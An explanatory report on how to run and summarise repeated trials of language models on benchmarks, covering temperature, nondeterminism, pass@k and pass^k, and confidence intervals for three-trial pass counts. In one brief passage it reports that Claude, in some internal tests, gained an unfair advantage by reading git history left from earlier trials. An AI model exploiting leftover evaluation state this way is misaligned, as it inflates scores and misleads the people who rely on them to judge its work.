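# Reporting Repeated-Trial Pass Counts for Language Models: Score Bands and What Three Trials Can Establish

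## Why repeated trials differ and what a pass count records

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt passes. Because the same model can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, many evaluators run each question several times, often three, and report how many attempts passed.

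SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from public code repositories. A model solves a problem by changing the code so that a set of automated tests passes. One problem, django-9296, asks for a small addition to the Paginator class of Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers can loop over its pages directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this problem repeatedly to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with the same settings each time. On one attempt, the model found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the attempt failed. On another, it searched more widely, found the correct place and passed.

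In this report, django-9296 is an item and each independent attempt at it is a trial. A run covers the whole benchmark once, with one trial per item. If three trials of django-9296 give a fail, a pass and a pass, the pass count is 2 of 3. Terms vary in the literature, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task".

### Sampling and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how uneven the weights are. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability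 is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" by convention means that the software always picks the most probable token.

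A single different token can change the outcome of a trial because the model computes every later token from the text before it. In the two attempts at django-9296, the first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", which led to a search inside one file. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", which led to a search through a whole directory. After that, the attempts had little in common.

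Lowering the temperature makes outputs more alike, but it can also change their quality. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a variant of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming. With one set of tools, it passed 31.4% of trials at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within random variation. *LLM4Trust* (2026) likewise found more consistent outputs at low temperature and no clear relation between temperature and accuracy across models. A pass rate therefore describes a model at a particular temperature, and an evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 for steadier results may not be measuring the performance users get.

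Evaluators cannot choose the temperature for many current models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it either.

### Variation at temperature zero

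Trials often produce different text even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw and should in theory make every trial the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B through SWE-bench Verified ten times at temperature 0 with identical settings, using R2E-Gym, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The share of items passed ranged from 19.8% (99 items) to 25.2% (126 items).

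The root cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on traffic, and the numerical routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article of September 2025, shows that a popular alternative explanation, the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work, is mostly wrong, because the calculations involved give identical results when a chip repeats them on identical input.

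To measure the effect, Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times on one model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical throughout. The fix slows the model down (42 seconds against 26 in a separate test), and an evaluator who rents a model over the internet cannot install it.

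Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) earlier found results that fit this account in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*. They set the temperature to 0 and, where the provider allowed it, fixed the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. These settings did not give repeatable answers across all the models and tests. Only a small Llama 3 model on a local Mac gave the same answers every time once they fixed its seed. They attributed this to the absence of distributed computing. A machine that handles one request at a time also has a constant batch size, which would explain the result equally well.

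Papers disagree somewhat about how much variation remains at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats it as small and confined to the few items on which two options are nearly tied. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) partly support this, since numerical noise barely affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Blackwell and colleagues, who asked questions with a single compass direction as the answer, also saw less variation at temperature 0 in most of their experiments.

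In a long task such as software repair, a model writes thousands of tokens, and at many points two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. The choice at any of these points can change the rest of the work. In six comparisons by Bjarnason and colleagues, the spread between runs was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting. Runs also differ on ordinary question answering. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight common tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

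### Variation from outside the model

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a well-known case in which GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. According to Anthropic's release notes for November 3, 2026, text from three models already in service, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. A watermark need not affect pass rates, but an evaluator who runs trials both before and after such a date cannot assume the settings stayed fixed. Scores can also differ between providers. Blackwell and colleagues sent the same test to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft and 90 times through OpenAI, and the mean scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small but statistically significant difference.

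When a model works as an agent, issuing commands to a computer and acting on the results, the computer becomes part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks. Under strict limits on memory and processing power, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. With no limits, it was 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. On one statistics item, some models begin by installing a lot of software, and under tight limits the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but they did not formally measure this.

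The grader, which decides whether a trial passed, can also add variation. Automated software tests usually give the same verdict on the same output, but a second language model used as a judge may not. Graders can also be consistently wrong. Anthropic found one that penalized the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Repeating the trials won't reveal this kind of error, because it lowers the result of every trial in the same way.

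### The binomial model

A model's total score can stay nearly the same across trials while its results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. The basic statistical model therefore gives each item its own pass probability p, the share of trials that the language model would pass in the long run with the prompt, temperature, tools and grader held fixed. For example, p may be 0.9 for one item and 0.5 for another.

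A trial then resembles the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds of the next, the number of passes K in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of orders in which k passes can occur among n trials. With n = 3 and p = 0.5, there are eight possible sequences of passes and fails, each with probability 1/8. One sequence has no passes, three have one, three have two, and one has three, so the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A model with an even chance of passing an item will therefore pass all three trials or fail all three a quarter of the time.

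Under this model, fail-pass-pass is as likely as pass-pass-fail for any value of p, so the order of the results adds no information about p beyond the pass count. In a fully deterministic system, p is either 0 or 1, so a second trial adds no information.

Fluctuating server traffic does not in itself break the model. If each trial meets its own random level of traffic, p is simply an average over those levels. The trouble starts when trials share their conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item has a pass probability of 0.9 on quiet days and 0.1 on busy ones, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. The long-run pass rate is 0.5, but the counts depend heavily on when the trials take place:

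| Passes in three trials | Each trial on a separate random day | All three trials on one random day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.365 |

Three trials on one day agree 73% of the time, compared with 25% for trials on separate days. An evaluator who saw only the counts would conclude the model was consistent on this item.

Real evaluations can break the assumptions in several ways. If the testing software stores answers and returns the stored text whenever a prompt recurs, the second and third trials only copy the first. Reusing a seed can have the same effect. *Predictable outputs*, part of the AI company Cohere's documentation, says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, at least until the model is updated. If a provider changes the model between the second trial and the third, the count mixes two values of p. Anthropic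 points out that trials are also not independent when they fail because a shared machine ran short of memory.

Agents can also leave traces that affect later trials. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of changes to the code, from previous trials. When this happens, later trials have better odds than the first, so the order of the results carries information that the pass count discards. Anthropic suggests starting every trial from a clean environment. It also suggests running coding tests at several times and on several days to average out the noise, although a longer testing period makes an update partway through more likely. This is one reason to record the model version and date of each trial.

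### Confidence intervals and the two questions a score can answer

An evaluator sees the count and wants to know p, or the average of p over a benchmark. A confidence interval is a range that shows how precisely the data determine that value. The procedure that produces it has a known success rate, usually 95%. If a hundred evaluators each collected fresh results and applied the procedure, about 95 of their ranges would contain the true value, but no single evaluator could tell whether theirs did. For one item with three trials, the range is very wide.

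A confidence interval estimates the long-run average, and the next result can easily fall outside it. Blackwell and colleagues recommend using a wider prediction interval for the next result. The ten runs of Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym had a mean of 22.3% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. By the usual calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 21.0% to 23.6%, while the prediction interval for one further run is about 18.0% to 26.6%. An eleventh run at 25% would fall within the prediction interval, so it would be no reason to think the model had changed.

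These figures cover only the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that are often conflated in a single score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of similar items from which the benchmark is assumed to be drawn.

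Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must also account for chance in which items were included in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, where some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also reports that a group of models scored roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of questions about logical validity, although the variation behind those averages differed. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across trials of the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

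Running more trials of the same items reduces the uncertainty that comes from inconsistency within an item, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. A hundred trials of django-9296 would estimate its pass probability quite precisely but provide almost no information about how the model would do on the next Django bug. A developer checking whether this week's version of a model does worse than last week's on the same test needs only benchmark accuracy. A company deciding whether to use the model to repair company code needs generalized accuracy, and has to consider whether its code resembles the benchmark's.

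## How trial results are summarised into a reported score

Three trials per item give an evaluator a list of pass counts, and there are several ways to turn that list into one percentage. Suppose a benchmark has ten items and a model's pass counts are 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. All four scores in this table describe that result correctly:

| Summary | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
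|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 16 of 30 trials | 53.3% | How often does a single attempt succeed? |
| Passed at least once | 7 of 10 items | 70% | On how many items do three attempts produce a success? |
| Passed at least twice | 5 of 10 items | 50% | On how many items do most of the three attempts succeed? |
| Passed all three times | 4 of 10 items | 40% | On how many items does every attempt succeed? |

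The highest score is 30 percentage points above the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the three items with mixed results. If each item had produced the same result in all three trials, the four scores would be equal.

### Mean pass rate

An item with c passes in n trials has a pass rate of c/n, and the mean pass rate is the average of these over all items. It estimates the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen item passes, which is what matters to someone who asks once and uses the answer. More trials per item make the estimate less variable but don't change its expected value.

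If some items have more trials than others, the evaluator should average within each item first, then across items. A model that passes one item in 5 out of 5 trials and fails another in its only trial has a mean pass rate of 50% across items, but it passes 83% of all trials.

Evaluators often report the mean pass rate as pass@1. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* uses avg@k for the mean over k trials. This is easy to confuse with pass@k, which usually means at least one pass in k trials. In the ten-item example, avg@3 is 53.3% and pass@3 is 70%.

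Some papers use pass@1 for the result of the first attempt alone. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) tests whether models can repair software when they can both edit the code and operate the running program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Three models each attempted all 105 items three times. On the 29 items about computer games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 37.9% on the first attempt, which the paper reports as pass@1, and averaged 50.6% over all three attempts.

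Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The three models had 24 mixed cases on the game items, meaning cases in which a model passed an item once or twice out of three attempts. Under constant conditions, a pass is as likely on the first attempt as on a later one, so about 14 of the 24 first attempts should have passed. Only 4 did, compared with 37 of the 48 later attempts. Chance would produce so few first-attempt passes about once in 30,000 evaluations, so something about the conditions probably changed after the first attempt. The 36 items about websites don't show this pattern. In their mixed cases, 9 first attempts passed, and about 9 were expected.

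### At least one pass

If an item has pass probability p, all k trials fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the item's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its items' pass@k values.

The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems with automated tests. Earlier researchers had generated exactly k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed, but the results of this method vary a lot from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and calculated, for values of k up to 100:

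pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k trials, and C(n − c, k) is the number of groups with only failures (zero if there are fewer than k failures). The fraction is therefore the share of groups with no pass. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value.

Substituting the observed pass rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator runs three trials. The true pass@3 is 0.875. The observed pass rate will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the corresponding estimates are 0, 0.70, 0.96 and 1. Weighted by those probabilities, the estimates average 0.75. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.875 with the same weights.

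Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. It suits work in which checking an attempt is quick and reliable, such as writing a program that has a complete set of tests. Pass@k can be much higher than the single-attempt score. One of their example problems had a pass probability of 0.005, so a single attempt would nearly always fail, but 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of including a success. For a version of Codex with extra training, the score rose from 37.7% with one attempt to 77.5% with 100.

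The best sampling settings also depend on which score is reported. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of the 100 attempts has to pass. An evaluator who reports both scores from one set of trials has to use a temperature that is not the best for at least one of them.

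### All trials passed

A company that lets a model handle customers' requests usually has no oracle to discard the bad attempts. For such uses, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials of an item pass, averaged over items. For a single item, this is pᵏ. The unbiased estimate is the share of groups of k trials that contain only passes:

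pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In τ-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. Software then checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the one correct state and given the customer the necessary information. The customer's instructions are the same in every trial of an item, but the wording of the conversation varies. A pass^k score therefore measures how reliably the agent succeeds despite both this variation and the randomness in its own output.

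OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of single trials on the shop items, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every item had a pass probability of 0.61, the chance of eight passes in a row would be only 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The pass probabilities must therefore have differed a great deal, with GPT-4o passing some items almost every time. Because of such differences, raising a benchmark's mean pass rate to the power k does not give its pass^k. In the ten-item example, it would give 15% for k = 3, but the model passed 40% of items all three times.

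### The limit of three trials

With three trials, the two formulas give only a few possible values for each item:

| Pass count | pass@1 and pass^1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An item with one pass has a pass@2 of 2/3 because two of the three possible pairs of trials include the pass. Averaging the table's values over the ten-item example gives a pass@2 of 63.3% and a pass^2 of 43.3%.

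The formulas stop at k = 3 because four trials cannot be chosen from three. No other formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass^4 from three trials either. Under the binomial model, the average of any score calculated from three trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most 3, but an unbiased estimate of pass^4 would have to average p⁴ for every possible p.

Two invented benchmarks illustrate this. In benchmark A, the model has a pass probability of 0.25 on half the items and 0.75 on the other half. In benchmark B, it always fails one item in eight, always passes another one in eight, and has a pass probability of 0.5 on the rest. On both benchmarks, three trials per item give, on average, 0 passes on 21.9% of items, 1 on 28.1%, 2 on 28.1% and 3 on 21.9%. Even with a million items, an evaluator could not tell A from B by their three-trial pass counts. Yet pass^10 is 2.8% on A and 12.6%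 on B, while pass@10 is 97.2% on A and 87.4% on B.

To report a score for k greater than 3, an evaluator must either run more trials or assume something about how pass probabilities are spread across items. In the second case, the score depends partly on the assumption.

### At least two of three and majority votes

Counting the items with at least two passes treats each item as a small election among its trials. For an item with pass probability p, the chance of at least two passes in three is

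3p² − 2p³

The probability that a majority of three trials pass is 0.97 when the pass probability p on each trial is 0.9, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.03 when p is 0.1. Majority voting therefore exaggerates differences between items by moving high pass probabilities closer to 1 and low ones closer to 0. It suits an evaluator who needs a single verdict per item, but it does not distinguish 2 passes from 3, or 1 pass from 0.

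A majority vote over answers sounds similar but measures something else. The software asks the model the same question several times and submits only the most common answer for grading. Suppose the correct answer is 12. If the model answers 12, 12 and 17, the vote passes. If it answers 12, 17 and 17, the vote fails. If it answers 12, 17 and 19, the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. With five answers of 12, 12, 17, 19 and 23, the vote passes even though three of the five are wrong.

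The vote doesn't use the grades of the individual answers, so it can be used when nobody knows the correct answer. The model together with the vote is a new system with its own pass probability, which can be lower than the model's. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote over three answers is correct only 35% of the time. Three answers make up only one trial of the voting system, so an evaluator who wants three trials needs nine answers. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which long programs rarely do.

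When the attempts are programs, software can also choose among them using the probabilities the model assigned to their tokens. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem and submitted the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability. This solved 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single program and 77.5% when an oracle chose from the 100. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than picking a program at random.

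A grader can also use votes. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each attempt three times and took the majority verdict. They also ran every item three times, but this is a separate count, since three verdicts on one attempt still make one trial. Measured against human reviewers' judgements, the majority verdict was no more accurate than a single verdict. Both agreed with the reviewers on 97.5% of checks of the changes an agent had made. On checks of the agent's final message, the single verdict agreed 93% of the time and the majority verdict 92%.

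### The full table of pass counts

A frequency table lists how many items had 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes. For the ten-item example, the numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 4, and a reader can calculate all four headline scores from them. Wang and colleagues published such tables for the website and game items. The figures are percentages of items, apart from the last column:

| Items | Model | 0 passes | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | Mean pass rate |
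|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 61.1 | 67.6% |
| Websites | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 52.8% |
| Websites | Claude Fable 5 | 38.9 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 41.7 | 52.8% |
| Games | GPT-6 Astra | 37.9 | 6.9 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 50.6% |
| Games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 | 3.4 | 24.1 | 3.4 | 20.7% |
| Games | Claude Fable 5 | 58.6 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 27.6% |

On the website items, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each passed 57 of 108 trials, so their mean pass rates are identical. However, Claude Fable 5 had one more item that it passed at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one more that it passed in all three trials. On the game items, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean pass rate of 20.7% does not show that it passed nine items at least once but only one in all three trials.

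For the other two groups of items, on mobile apps and on running online services, the paper gives only the first-attempt score and the share of items passed at least once. On the online services, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on the first attempt and passed 90% of items at least once. A reader cannot work out from those figures how many items it passed all three times.

Yang and colleagues report three summaries of their results on MultiVerse, in which models carry out errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. Twelve models attempted each of 396 items three times under each of five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 71,280 trials. On average, the mean pass rate was 49.2%, and models passed 32.9% of items all three times and 65.6% at least once.

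With three trials per item, readers can reconstruct the whole frequency table from these three numbers. Out of every 100 items, 34.4 had no passes and 32.9 had three, which leaves 32.7 with one or two. A mean of 49.2% corresponds to 147.6 passes per 100 items. The items with three passes account for 98.7 of these, leaving 48.9 for the items with one or two. About 16.5 items therefore had one pass and 16.2 had two, so about 49.1% of items had at least two passes.

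The summaries do not always rank models in the same order. GPT-6 Astra led MultiVerse on mean pass rate (68.6%) and on items passed all three times (59.8%). Claude Fable 5 passed the most items at least once (77.6%, against Astra's 76.8%), but passed only 51.0% all three times. The contrast is larger between two lower-ranked models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kimi passed 71.2% of items at least once, against Gemini's 67.3%, but only 26.5% all three times, against Gemini's 34.8%.

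More trials per item allow a more detailed table. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks and sorted the tasks by whether a model passed none, some or all of the attempts. These are the results for the 25 tasks in which a simulated colleague supplies information and changes instructions along the way:

| Model | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 1–7 times | Tasks passed all 8 times | Mean pass rate |
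|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 18 | 1 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 9 | 5 | 42.5% |

A different model leads on each summary measure. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean pass rate, Grok 4.7 had the most tasks passed at least once (22 of 25), and GPT-6.1 Sol had the most tasks passed in every trial (5 of 25). Rupawalla found the differences in mean pass rate inconclusive because there were so few tasks.

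The middle column combines tasks that a model passed once with tasks it passed seven times. Rupawalla recovers some of this detail by also reporting pass^2 and pass^4. GPT-6.1 Sol's score falls from 36.3% for two attempts to 28.6% for four and 20% for eight. Grok's falls from 16.0% to 3.1% and then to 0, so it passed many tasks only a few times each. Rupawalla notes that the attempts must be independent and the setup must stay fixed for these figures to predict how often every attempt in a new series would pass.

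Someone also has to define a pass before passes can be counted. In Bank-World, each attempt earns a score between 0 and 1, and only a full score counts as a pass. On the 25 tasks without a simulated colleague, Gemini had a higher average score than Opus (0.51 against 0.44) but a lower pass rate (38.5% against 42.0%), because Gemini more often earned partial scores, which don't count towards the pass rate.

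A frequency table can also help find faulty items. While writing τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each shop item more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those it rarely or never passed for ambiguous instructions. A zero does not always mean that the item is faulty. In Bank-World, all four models failed one task in all eight attempts. Rupawalla traced one of these failures and found that the model had read how much of a loan the customer had already used but left it out of the calculation.

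### The number of trials and the word "solved"

Scores for passing "at least once" or "every time" mean little without the number of trials. Adding trials can never lower the share of items passed at least once or raise the share passed every time. Grok's 88% for at least one pass in eight attempts is therefore not comparable with a model's score for at least one pass in three, even on the same tasks. Mean pass rates can be compared across different numbers of trials.

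The setup sections of the three 2026 papers do not explain why they use three or eight trials. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to measure how many more items two further attempts would add, but one or four further attempts would also have shown the effect of retrying. Yang and colleagues use their three runs to check how repeatable the results are. Rupawalla builds on the method of τ-bench, whose published results also go up to eight trials. Cost probably explains much of the choice. A fourth run of MultiVerse would have required another 23,760 trials, and Lambert cites an estimate of more than $100,000 for thorough testing on a modern set of agent benchmarks.

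The word "solved" can refer to any of these summaries. Yang and colleagues report that 394 of MultiVerse's 396 items, or 99.5%, were solved at least once. They use this figure, appropriately, to show that the items are solvable. But each item had 180 trials by twelve models, and the best model had a mean pass rate of 68.6%.

Suppose a report says only that a model "solved 70%" of the ten items, with three trials each. If "solved" means passed at least once, the mean pass rate could be from 23.3%, with one pass on each of seven items, to 70%, with three passes on each. If it means passed every time, the mean could be from 70%, with no passes on the other three items, to 90%, with two passes on each of them.

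## What three trials show about a single item

Suppose a model passes django-9296 in all three trials. Its observed pass rate is 100%, but its pass probability p may be well below that. A model with p = 0.8 passes all three trials about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and a model with p = 0.5 does so one time in eight. To learn anything about this item, an evaluator has to work out which values of p fit the result.

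### The exact interval

The most cautious of the common methods is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. It excludes a value of p only if that value makes the observed count, or a more extreme one, very unlikely. For a 95% interval, "very unlikely" means a probability below 2.5%, because the method splits the 5% allowed for error equally between the two ends.

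For 3 of 3, the lower end is the value of p at which a model passes all three trials 2.5% of the time:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.292

Three passes would be even less likely with any smaller p. The method excludes nothing at the upper end, since a model with p = 1 always passes all three trials. The interval for 3 of 3 is therefore 29% to 100%. Swapping passes and fails gives 0% to 71% for 0 of 3.

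A mixed count needs an equation for each end. For 1 of 3, the upper end is the p at which a model passes at most once 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.906

The lower end is the p at which a model passes at least once 2.5% of the time. This gives 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.008. The table sets the results beside two other 95% intervals, the Wilson interval and the normal interval of introductory textbooks:

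| Pass count | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 71% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% | 6% to 79% | −20% to 87% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% | 21% to 94% | 13% to 120% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

Every value of p from 30% to 70% lies inside all four Clopper-Pearson intervals, so no result of three trials can rule out a pass probability in that range. A count of one or two passes excludes only values near 0 or 1.

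### Why the normal interval has zero width

The normal interval adds and subtracts a margin around the observed pass rate, here written p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The square root estimates how much the observed rate would vary from one set of n trials to another. It should depend on the true p, but the evaluator doesn't know p and uses p̂ instead. If all three trials have the same result, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and so is the margin. An evaluator who reports "100% ± 0%" after three passes is claiming certainty from only three trials. With one or two passes, the formula gives impossible values, such as an upper limit of 120% for two passes.

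Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that for any fixed number of trials, the normal interval's coverage falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Textbooks often allow the normal interval only if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, which is impossible with three trials. Even meeting this condition doesn't make the interval reliable. With p = 0.5, the paper reports coverage of 95.1% at 17 trials but only 91.9% at 40.

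Language model evaluators commonly use the same formula and usually justify it with the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested the formula on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, the smallest with three results. The simulated results represent answers to different questions, but the mathematics is the same for three trials of one item. With three results per dataset, the normal interval's coverage was far below its stated level.

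With n = 3, the interval always misses p after 0 or 3 passes, unless p is exactly 0 or 1, so it can contain p only after 1 or 2 passes. The combined probability of those two counts is 3p(1 − p), which is never more than 75%. An interval with a stated confidence of 95% therefore contains the true value at most 75% of the time.

The bootstrap, another popular method, fails for a similar reason. It repeatedly draws three results at random from the three observed ones, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. If all three trials passed, every redrawn set also contains three passes, so the average doesn't vary. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, used a bootstrap with three trials per mathematics problem and note that problems with unanimous results contribute no variance. Mixed counts give the widest possible range. With 2 of 3, a redrawn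 set contains three fails 3.7% of the time and three passes 29.6% of the time, so the middle 95% of averages stretches from 0% to 100%.

### What the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals guarantee

The Wilson interval, which the American statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, also relies on the normal distribution. However, it calculates the expected variation from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. A candidate stays in the interval if

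|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 3 of 3, p̂ is 1. Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p leaves 1 − p ≤ 1.28p, so p must be at least 0.44. The general solution for a count with observed rate p̂, writing z for 1.96, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even if p̂ is 0 or 1, the term z²/4n² keeps the interval from shrinking to a point.

Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider because the method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible p. The Wilson method only approximates 95%, and its coverage can be above or below that for a particular p. The difference is large at n = 3, as these exact coverages show:

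| True p | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 48.0% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | 24.3% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 13.5% | 85.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.9% | 97.0% | nearly 100% |
| Average over all p from 0 to 1 | 50% | 96% | 99% |

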